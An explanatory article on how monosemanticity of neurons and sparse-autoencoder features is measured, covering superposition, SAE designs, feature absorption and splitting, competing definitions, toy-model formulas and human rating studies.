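# Measuring monosemanticity: how features are scored and why the scores are hard to compare

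## What monosemanticity is and why no single number measures it

A unit inside an artificial neural network is monosemantic when it responds to one concept, such as text in Arabic script, and polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts. Monosemanticity is a term from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal computations. Such an explanation has to start from parts that a person can understand one at a time, and much of the field's recent work has gone into finding them. Researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a part has a single meaning, and whether one method finds more such parts than another.

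### Neurons with several meanings

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. Each output of a layer is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. A layer with *d* neurons turns every input into a list of *d* numbers, which is a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space. In the most convenient case, a concept would have its own neuron, with an activation that is high when the concept is present and near zero otherwise.

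Some neurons behave this way, but many do not. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To test whether it detects a shape that cats and cars share, they generated images that excite it strongly. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Language models contain similar neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic found a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

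Neurons with several meanings make a network hard to read because the possible relations between their meanings multiply. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation for these mixtures is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in small artificial networks. According to the hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern spread over many neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with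 *n*. The slight overlap between these directions causes interference, so when one concept is present, the activations look as if several others were faintly present too. Interference stays low when concepts are sparse, because concepts that occur rarely seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

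Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example that can be worked by hand. Suppose two neurons must represent colours made of red, green and blue. Assign red the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), so that the three point to the corners of a triangle. Both neurons are polysemantic. The first goes up with red and down with green or blue. Two different colours can also share a point. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, is represented by (1/3, 0), and so is a salmon colour with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If no colour may contain more than two of the three components, the salmon is excluded and each point represents only one colour. The same assumption, that only a few concepts are present at a time, gives researchers hope of undoing superposition in real networks.

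In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues caution that observing polysemantic neurons does not establish that superposition causes them. Bricken and colleagues had already given a small counterexample, in which a single neuron can only be on or off and there are four mutually exclusive, equally common concepts, A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training to predict the next word therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, although no superposition is involved. The team also trained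 networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still did not become monosemantic, so a measure of superposition cannot replace a measure of monosemanticity.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts correspond to directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the model's activations. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with one layer and 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion activation vectors and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units, studying one with 4,096 most closely. Researchers call the learned units features and the full set of them a dictionary.

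An SAE handles each activation vector *x* in two steps. First, an encoder computes how strongly every feature fires:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

In words: subtract a fixed offset *b_d* from the activations, multiply by a matrix of learned weights *W_e*, add a second offset *b_e*, and set every negative result to zero, which is all that the function ReLU does. The result is a long list of numbers *f_i*, one per feature, and after successful training most of them are zero on any given input. Then a decoder rebuilds the original vector from the features that fired:

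$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *d_i* is the direction of feature *i* in activation space, always of length one, and the sum adds up the directions in proportion to how strongly their features fire. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the feature activations and is weighted by λ. The directions must have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to match. Neither term measures whether people can understand the features. Researchers hope that they will be understandable if the dictionary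 rebuilds each vector from only a few of them.

Three quantities recur in almost every paper on SAEs. L0 is the number of features active on an input, usually averaged over many tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). Researchers want to keep L0 small, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training gets no signal from it and the original SAEs use the L1 penalty as a substitute. Reconstruction error, usually reported as mean squared error (MSE), is the first term of the loss. Dead features are those that never or almost never fire. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) counted a feature as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens. Up to 90 percent of features died in the paper's runs without countermeasures, compared with 7 percent in a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4 with countermeasures.

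Most later designs change how the SAE enforces sparsity:

- Gated SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the choice of which features fire from the estimate of how strongly, because the L1 penalty otherwise pushes activations below their proper size.
- TopK SAEs, from Gao and colleagues, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations on each input.
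- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each feature its own learned threshold, below which it stays at zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keep the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.
- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries of increasing size together and require each to rebuild the input without help from the larger ones, which pushes the earliest features towards general concepts.

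### The search for an equivalent of test loss

A language model's test loss, its prediction error on text it has not seen, shows fairly well whether training worked. A low test loss for an SAE shows only that it reconstructs activations well. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had spent quite some time looking for a number that would show whether an SAE had worked and "have yet to find anything satisfactory". They wanted a person to be able to describe when each feature fires, in a way that holds up on varied text. The feature's effects on later layers should agree with that description, and the features together should account for a good share of what the layer does. Only the last requirement has an obvious measure, the language model's loss when it runs on the reconstructed activations.

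Their first candidate came from information theory. It treats the best dictionary as the one that minimises the total information in the autoencoder and the data together, much as the best compression scheme gives the shortest file when the decoding instructions count towards its length. In practice, runs with hundreds of active features per input and a low reconstruction error could have a lower total than runs with fewer active features and a higher error. In general the total did not track sparsity or how interpretable the features seemed to the researchers. The team was therefore using its own impressions as a standard for judging the number. Any proposed replacement for human judgement has to be shown to work, and so far human judgement has been the most available way to check.

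The team fell back on four guides. The first was manual inspection, which means looking at the inputs where a feature fires and judging whether they make sense together. This addresses the right property directly, but first impressions could mislead. Several times, a feature looked like nonsense until someone studied it more closely. The paper also reports a more formal exercise in which a person scored features by hand.

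Feature density, the second guide, covers how many features are alive and the percentage of tokens on which each one fires. The researchers called it extremely useful, and it does show when most features in a dictionary are dead or fire on nearly everything. But they said they did not understand well what the distribution of densities should look like. Density also cannot distinguish a feature for one rare concept from a feature for two, because a feature that fired on both Hebrew text and DNA sequences would still fire on very few tokens.

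Reconstruction loss was on the list because the dictionary was meant to explain the layer, and it cannot do that if it misses much of the layer's activity. The last guide was toy models, in which the researchers used artificial data and compared the SAE's output with a known correct answer. These were crucial early on, but they test the training method, and a method that succeeds on artificial data may still fail on a language model's activations, for which nobody knows the correct answer.

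### Good reconstruction with muddled features

Reconstruction loss is the easiest of the four guides to compute, and together with L0 it has become the standard way to compare SAEs. Researchers plot the two against each other and prefer the design with the lower error at a given sparsity. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example of how this comparison can go wrong.

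Suppose a language model represents two concepts, "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", by two directions *s* and *w* at right angles, each of length one. The activation vector for "sun" is then *s*, and the vector for "short" is *s* + *w* because it also starts with S. A person would want one feature along *s* and another along *w*. On the word "short", both would fire with strength 1, for an L0 of 2 and a penalty of 2λ. If the second feature instead pointed halfway between *s* and *w*, it could produce *s* + *w* on its own at a strength of √2, with the first feature inactive. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the second reduces L0 on this word to 1 and the penalty to about 1.41λ. The second dictionary therefore has a lower loss, even though its first feature responds to words that start with S except "short" and its second feature combines two concepts.

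Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption and confirmed it in a toy model with four concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept could occur only alongside another, absorption appeared between those two but not the others. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. In one for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, a feature that looks like a detector of initial S does not fire on "short", and a feature for the word "short" represents the initial S instead. Casual inspection would miss the problem because nearly everything that activates the first feature does begin with S.

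Absorption requires one concept to imply another, but an SAE can also merge independent concepts. Bussmann and colleagues describe how an SAE can replace separate features for "red" and "triangle" with a single feature for red triangles, because one active feature is sparser than two. *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that an SAE with too few features for the concepts in its data also mixes correlated concepts into the features it has, because this lowers the reconstruction error. Raising the L1 penalty did not fix this.

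In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 known concepts, of which 11 were present on average, and built by hand the dictionary that matched those concepts exactly. With only five features allowed to be active per input, the hand-built dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE reached 2.73 with features that mixed correlated concepts. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse on a plot of sparsity against reconstruction. They also proved that when the limit is below the true L0 (here 11), the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. When they set the limit to 11, training recovered the 50 concepts exactly. The objective can thus lead to the correct dictionary, but only if the number of active concepts is already known, and nobody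 knows that number for a language model.

An SAE could in principle get the best possible score on both numbers and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues observe that an SAE with infinitely many features, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by keeping a separate feature for each.

### Three questions that one score cannot answer

Measurement is confusing partly because papers use the same numbers to answer different questions. One question is whether a particular feature is monosemantic. To answer it, we can mostly ignore the rest of the dictionary and look at which inputs make the feature fire, weakly as well as strongly, and how its firing affects the model's output.

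A dictionary can have only monosemantic features and still be worse than another. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks in a larger dictionary. Each new feature may be perfectly monosemantic, but the dictionary no longer has a feature for punctuation, a concept the language model may well use. A comparison of dictionaries therefore has to count missing concepts and dead or duplicated features as well as clean ones. It also has to allow for chance. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, and that few published comparisons check whether two designs differ by more than two runs of the same design do. Some comparisons do not measure monosemanticity at all. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*,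 for example, reports better reconstruction at equal sparsity and infers, without testing, that its features should be about as interpretable as TopK's because the methods are similar.

Judging whether the field is progressing requires results that are comparable across papers, models and years. A better reconstruction score in each new paper does not make them comparable. Barez and colleagues note that studies of SAE designs use different baselines, models and criteria, that rankings change with the metric, and that gains in sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably carry over to practical tasks. They list the lack of accepted evaluation standards among the open problems. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four families of interpretability methods more generally, by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict a model's behaviour.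 No family meets all three criteria. SAEs receive a "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction, and fail on reproducibility.

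## Defining a single concept precisely enough to measure

Measuring whether a feature responds to one concept requires a definition of what counts as doing so, and researchers use different ones. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, note that the field has no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity. Their own definition requires the inputs that activate a feature to resemble one another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists five criteria in current use: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a particular concept, a short description fits its behaviour, it plays a single causal role in the model, or it cannot be split into smaller components. A unit can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

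### Four working definitions

For someone measuring a single feature, the choice mostly comes down to four definitions, each with its own blind spot.

| A feature is monosemantic if... | What to measure | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| one concept explains its strongest activations | how often the concept is present in the inputs that activate the feature most | a second concept that activates it only weakly |
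| one concept explains its whole activation range | the same share, in samples from every activation strength | cases where the concept is present and the feature does not fire |
| it is both specific and sensitive | also how often the feature fires when the concept is present | whether the rest of the model uses the feature |
| its effects on the output match what activates it | how the output changes when researchers switch the feature off or force it on | two concepts, each with its own matching effect |

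Looking only at the strongest activations takes the least work, because a person can read the top twenty inputs and see whether they have something in common. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic on this test because their other meanings appear only at weaker activations.

Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Neither measure is very useful alone. A feature that fired on every token would be perfectly sensitive to every concept, and one that fired on a single Arabic word would be perfectly specific to Arabic script. The absorbed feature for words starting with S has high specificity but incomplete sensitivity, because it does not fire on "short". Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity because polysemantic neurons typically fire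 on clearly unrelated things, and a feature that fires only in one rare context does not.

A unit's effects on the output matter because a sparse autoencoder learns only from activations, and might pick up a regularity in the text that the rest of the model never uses. But a unit whose effects match its triggers can still have more than one meaning. In the one-neuron model described earlier, the neuron fires on both A and B and raises the predictions that belong to each, so it is polysemantic even though its effects match its triggers exactly.

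### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues closely studied one feature that fires on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, in enough detail to compare the definitions. They picked it partly because a simple program can replace human judgement in recognising Arabic script, which occupies known blocks of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The program, which they call a proxy, gives each string *s* the score log(*P*(*s* | Arabic script) / *P*(*s*)). The score is positive if the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the dataset as a whole.

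Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fires, about 620 times its normal share. Among tokens where the activation is above 5, 98 percent are Arabic script. Anyone who judges by strong activations would readily call this feature monosemantic.

When the feature is barely active, only 25 percent of the tokens are Arabic script, so the feature fails a strict whole-range definition. That share is still about 190 times the normal one, and weak activations matter less because, in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation. Most of this feature's total activation falls on Arabic script. This is a reasonable argument for weighting tokens by activation strength, but the heavier the weighting, the closer the whole-range definition comes to the one that uses only strong activations.

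Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same pattern in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Abstract concepts have no Unicode block, so the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations per feature from 0 (the described concept is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the activating text). A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge scored highly where it fired strongly, but its weaker activations were often on text about other bridges, monuments or tourist attractions. The paper suggests that the model may use activation strength to represent its confidence that the concept is present, or that the feature may fire weakly on related ideas. It also suggests that the autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, that overlapping directions may interfere, or that the description may be slightly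 wrong.

These explanations lead to different conclusions about whether the feature is monosemantic. A feature that fires weakly on similar bridges represents one concept with unclear boundaries, while a feature whose direction is slightly off may also represent part of another concept. Counting mismatched tokens gives the same result in both cases.

The Arabic-script feature does less well on sensitivity. In a random sample of text, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the". The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the last of them. Other features for Arabic script fire in exactly those places, so the gaps are systematic, and the single feature is an incomplete detector of Arabic script. Its sensitivity would be higher if the concept were defined as "the final token of an Arabic character,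 except in the prefix al-", but nobody would have proposed that definition in advance.

Bricken and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the proxy, over 40 million tokens. Correlation combines specificity and sensitivity, so a low value doesn't show which of the two is low. For a rare concept and a feature that is either on or off, the correlation is close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity. In that case, 0.74 could mean that both are 74 percent, or that specificity is 100 percent and sensitivity is 55 percent.

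The correlation also depends on the quality of the proxy. A feature for DNA sequences reached 0.8 against its own proxy, and in a sample of cases where the two disagreed, the feature was usually right. For example, the proxy had missed sequences containing a space. A feature for base64, an encoding that writes binary data as letters, digits and two symbols, reached only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to a proxy so broad that it also matches hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. We therefore can't conclude from these correlations that the Arabic feature is twice as monosemantic as the base64 one.

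The feature's effects on the output fit the Arabic-script interpretation well. The researchers multiplied the feature's direction by the model's later weights to estimate which next tokens it makes more likely, and the tokens that stood out were Arabic characters and pieces of them. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic script and improved its predictions only for punctuation that other scripts share. When the researchers held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, the generated text also matched their interpretation.

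Such agreement is hard to turn into a score. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, also had an Arabic-script feature. The two features' activations correlated at 0.91, but their effects on the output scores correlated at only 0.23, because small and apparently random effects on thousands of irrelevant tokens outweighed the few that mattered. Two features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE, had activations that correlated at 0.98. Their effects correlated negatively, even though both features raise the probability of the full stop that comes next.

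### Exact measures for toy models

In an artificial network, the researcher decides what the concepts are and needs no proxy. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, every concept *i* has a direction *W_i* in the network's hidden layer, and the length of *W_i* shows how fully the network represents it. They define a quantity called feature dimensionality, where "feature" means one of these known concepts:

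$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here *Ŵ_i* is *W_i* rescaled to length one. The denominator adds up how far each concept, including *i* itself, extends along the direction of *i*. A concept scores 1 if no other concept extends along its direction, and 0 if the network does not represent it.

Suppose two concepts share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, with *W*₁ = 1 and *W*₂ = −1. For each, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each scores 1/2. In the earlier colour example, red, green and blue point to the corners of a triangle, and the directions for any two colours each extend half a unit backwards along the third. Each colour therefore scores 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, and the three scores add up to 2, the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues found that scores in trained toy networks cluster at fractions like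 these.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity and write it differently:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the first formula by the squared length of *W_i* gives the second. The capacities of all concepts add up to at most the number of dimensions, so a network has limited capacity to divide among them. In the paper's toy model, the best division gives the most important concepts a full dimension each, gives the least important ones nothing, and has the rest share dimensions.

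Both formulas measure superposition, and neither refers to individual neurons. Scherlis and colleagues note that capacity stays the same when all the directions rotate together. For example, two concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have their own neuron. Rotating both by 45 degrees moves them to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The directions are still at right angles, so both concepts keep a capacity of 1. But the second neuron's activation now rises equally for either concept, so that neuron is polysemantic even though there is no superposition.

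*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives a formula for the neuron itself:

$$r = \frac{\max(a_1, \dots, a_n)}{\max(0, a_1) + \dots + \max(0, a_n)}$$

Here *a*₁ to *a_n* are the neuron's activations when each of the *n* concepts is present alone, at unit strength. The score *r* is the neuron's strongest response divided by the sum of its responses to all concepts. The paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. It calls a neuron monosemantic if *r* is above 0.999 and describes the exact cut-off as arbitrary.

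The neuron that rises equally for two concepts scores 1/2, although both concepts have full capacity. In the opposed pair, a single neuron rises for one concept and falls below zero for the other. The formula leaves out the negative response, so the neuron scores 1, although each concept has a dimensionality of only 1/2. Someone who used dimensionality to rank networks by monosemanticity would get both cases wrong by this measure.

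### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A network may also merge concepts because merging lowers its loss, as in the one-neuron model. Bricken and colleagues expect the same in models trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction. With squared error, polysemantic and monosemantic solutions may do equally well.

The dimensionality formula does not distinguish the neuron that fires on both A and B from one that A and B push in opposite directions. If the neuron responds to A and B with +1 and to C and D with 0, then A and B score 1/2 each, the same as the opposed pair, because squaring removes the sign. With the opposed pair, the sign still shows which concept is present, but when both concepts produce the same response, nothing later in the network can recover the difference from that neuron. Bricken and colleagues count the merged neuron as polysemantic without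 superposition, so a score of 1/2 can occur with or without superposition.

The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways neurons can appear polysemantic without superposition. For example, a small network could multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*, by using the identity *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, with some neurons approximating each square. A researcher who varies one input at a time would find a neuron that fires when either *x* or *y* is large and might call it polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. One could also say that *x* + *y* is the real concept and that the neuron represents it cleanly. Networks might also represent some concepts non-linearly, or memorise data in a dense code with no meaningful parts. The essay doesn't demonstrate these cases in a real model, and it still attributes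 a substantial share of polysemanticity to superposition.

### How narrow a concept may be

The toy-model formulas all start from a finished list of concepts, and the result depends on how finely the list divides them. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, which seems to fire on every token of base64 strings. If "base64" is one concept on the list, this feature has *r* = 1. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, three features cover the same text. One fires mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on strings that encode ordinary text. If the list treats these as three separate concepts, and the original feature responds to all of them equally, it has *r* = 1/3, although the feature itself is the same. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains many more base64 features.

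This is called feature splitting, and the new features differ in what they predict. Those for letters and digits predict largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives other digits a much lower score. This is because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit means that something else comes next. Splitting goes much further in one of the larger dictionaries, which has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. In a small dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger one, a narrower version for machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

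*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a feature as monosemantic only relative to a set of concepts at a stated granularity. Researchers can check the match between features and concepts directly in an artificial setting, but nobody can list the concepts in a language model, so the evidence there also depends on the text sample and on who writes and judges the descriptions.

### Whether one level of detail is correct

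One reply to the problem is that the right level exists but researchers have yet to reach it. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A smaller dictionary represents the same set with fewer, broader features. On this view, the exact size of a dictionary matters less than it seems, and the single base64 feature summarises several true ones.

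Elhage and colleagues had already looked for a definition of a feature that does not depend on the observer. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". Requiring that people understand the property would exclude, for instance, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model discovered before any chemist did. They provisionally defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

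There is some evidence that an ideal set of features exists. When Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers trained from different random starts, the typical feature in one had a counterpart in the other with an activation correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The low overlap that Barez and colleagues report between autoencoders trained on the same data is evidence against it. Unlimited dictionary size would not be enough to find the set, since an infinitely large dictionary could keep a separate feature for every activation vector. The ideal set would have to come from the structure of the model, and no one has an independent way to find it.

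The conjecture also requires each true feature to have one meaning. An essay on the foundations of this research, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, calls this the monosemanticity assumption and says it is difficult even to state precisely. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found that, across three models, combinations of units consistently matched units of meaning substantially better than the best single unit did, so in practice a concept may have no feature of its own to find.

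The alternative is to let the purpose set the level of detail. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two of the criteria in use define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and breaking it down further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level. A single base64 feature is enough for someone who wants to know whether a text contains encoded data, since splitting it adds nothing. It fails the second criterion for someone explaining the model's next-token predictions, because splitting it into letters and digits improves the explanation.

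Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for errors in code that shows the same dependence. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on division by zero, array overflows and functions called with the wrong type of input. When the researchers forced the feature on, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they forced it strongly negative, the model predicted the output of faulty code as if the fault were absent. "Error in code" therefore works as one variable for steering the model, but it combines several concepts if the goal is to find overflow bugs.

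The purpose also determines which mistakes are tolerable. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* considers a safety monitor that shuts a system down when the code-error feature fires too much. The feature fires on many things that are not code errors, so the monitor would raise too many false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor would then miss some real errors.

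If concepts are tied to purposes, almost any unit passes when the concept is broad enough. Even the neuron that mixes academic citations with Korean text would be monosemantic for "text found online". The causal requirement is meant to prevent this, because a separate unit for each kind of text would explain the model's predictions far better than one unit for online text. With that requirement, the purpose-relative reply is the more useful of the two for measurement, because a researcher can state the concept and its level of detail before computing any score, whereas nobody can yet compare a feature with the ideal set.

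### Correct features that look meaningless

Even with the right level of detail, a sparse autoencoder could recover exactly what the model represents and still produce features that people cannot interpret. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics sees the direction's activation rise when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. The two cases look unrelated, so the researcher concludes that the direction is polysemantic.

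The design of the network can have a similar effect. In a one-layer transformer, a feature with activation *a* changes the score of each possible next token by roughly a fixed amount times *a*. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is then

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = c \, e^{a(l_1 - l_2)}$$

where *l*₁ and *l*₂ are the fixed amounts for the two tokens and *c* stands for the influence of everything else. If *c* stays the same, the ratio can only rise or only fall as *a* grows. Now suppose that the phrase "outside it was" continues with "light" or "dark" depending on the hour. The odds of "light" rise until midday and fall afterwards, so a single feature whose activation increased with the hour could not produce them. The model would need several features acting together, or a feature for something else, such as closeness to midday. An autoencoder that found these would be right about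 the model, but an annotator who expected a feature for the time of day would not find one.

Bricken and colleagues found a milder case among the three base64 features. The feature for encoded text followed no obvious rule. They got a clue from its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces in base64. When they decoded the strings that activated the feature most, they found readable characters, which they did not find in the decoded top strings for the other two features. An annotator who looked only at the encoded strings could reasonably have marked the feature as incoherent.

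## Rating features by hand

In a rating study, researchers draw a sample of neurons or features, show people text on which each one fires, and record whether they find a single meaning in it. Whether an annotator recognises what a feature responds to depends on which examples they see, how long they look and what they have to decide, so researchers fix these conditions in advance. The main studies of language models date from 2022 to 2024 and mostly cover models that are small by today's standards, so the percentages they report are out of date. Their designs are still useful because anyone planning a new study has to make the same choices.

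Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used ratings to judge a change to the transformer itself. They replaced the function that sets each neuron's activation with a new one, which they call SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. If only one of four neurons is active, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), its activation stays at about 4. If all four are equally active, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), each drops to 1/4. The function therefore favours concepts that have a neuron to themselves over concepts spread across many neurons. Used alone, the function made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50 percent smaller, but an extra normalisation step, which rescales the layer's whole output, removed this loss in performance. Members of the team then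 rated neurons to see whether they had become easier to understand.

Later studies mostly rated SAE features. Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAE designs in both the Gated SAE paper and the JumpReLU paper. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared randomly chosen features with features that matter for a particular task. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) rated features from every layer of a small model.

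| Study | Comparison | Sample | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | neurons with and without SoLU | 660 neurons | interpretable or not |
| Bricken and colleagues | features and neurons | 412 activation intervals from 162 units | 0 to 14 points |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gated | Gated and standard SAEs | 342 features | yes, maybe, no |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU | JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs | 405 ratings | yes, maybe, no |
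| Marks and colleagues | random and task-relevant units | 30 units per task, plus random ones | 0 to 100 |
| Kissane and colleagues | layers of a model | 30 features per layer | interpretable or not |

### Sampling the units

Researchers usually draw units at random, because the examples in papers tend to be the clearest ones. Bricken and colleagues had picked the Arabic-script feature and a few others because they were easy to analyse, so they ran their rating study to find out about the rest. Elhage and colleagues drew 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models, which had between 1 and 64 layers, and 60 from an ordinary model of each size. They added 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation step but not SoLU, to separate the effects of the two changes.

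Most samples exclude some features. Of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary, Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 that never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million. Almost none of the extremely rare features had made sense to them, and they suspected that training produces such features by accident. Excluding them is reasonable for studying what a typical working feature looks like. But the result then describes only 89 percent of the dictionary, and a method that produced twice as many useless features would not score any lower.

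Sampling features with equal probability can also miss some that fire very often. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that features firing on more than 10 percent of tokens tended to be less interpretable. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features, fewer than 0.06 percent fired that often, or fewer than about 79, so a random sample of a hundred or so would probably contain none. But 79 such features would make up at least about eight of the features active on an average token. A study that sampled features in proportion to how often they fire would draw them often.

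How much the selection matters is clearest in the ratings from Marks and colleagues, who worked with Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They looked for the features with the largest effect on two tasks. One was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and the other was telling a person's profession from a short biography. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean ratings were:

| | Drawn at random | Top 30 for verb agreement | Top 30 for professions |
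|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

Random features scored 20 points higher than random neurons, and the features that mattered for the profession task scored 29 points higher than random features. A paper that reports ratings for the features used in an analysis can therefore show a much higher figure than one that reports ratings for a random sample from the same dictionary.

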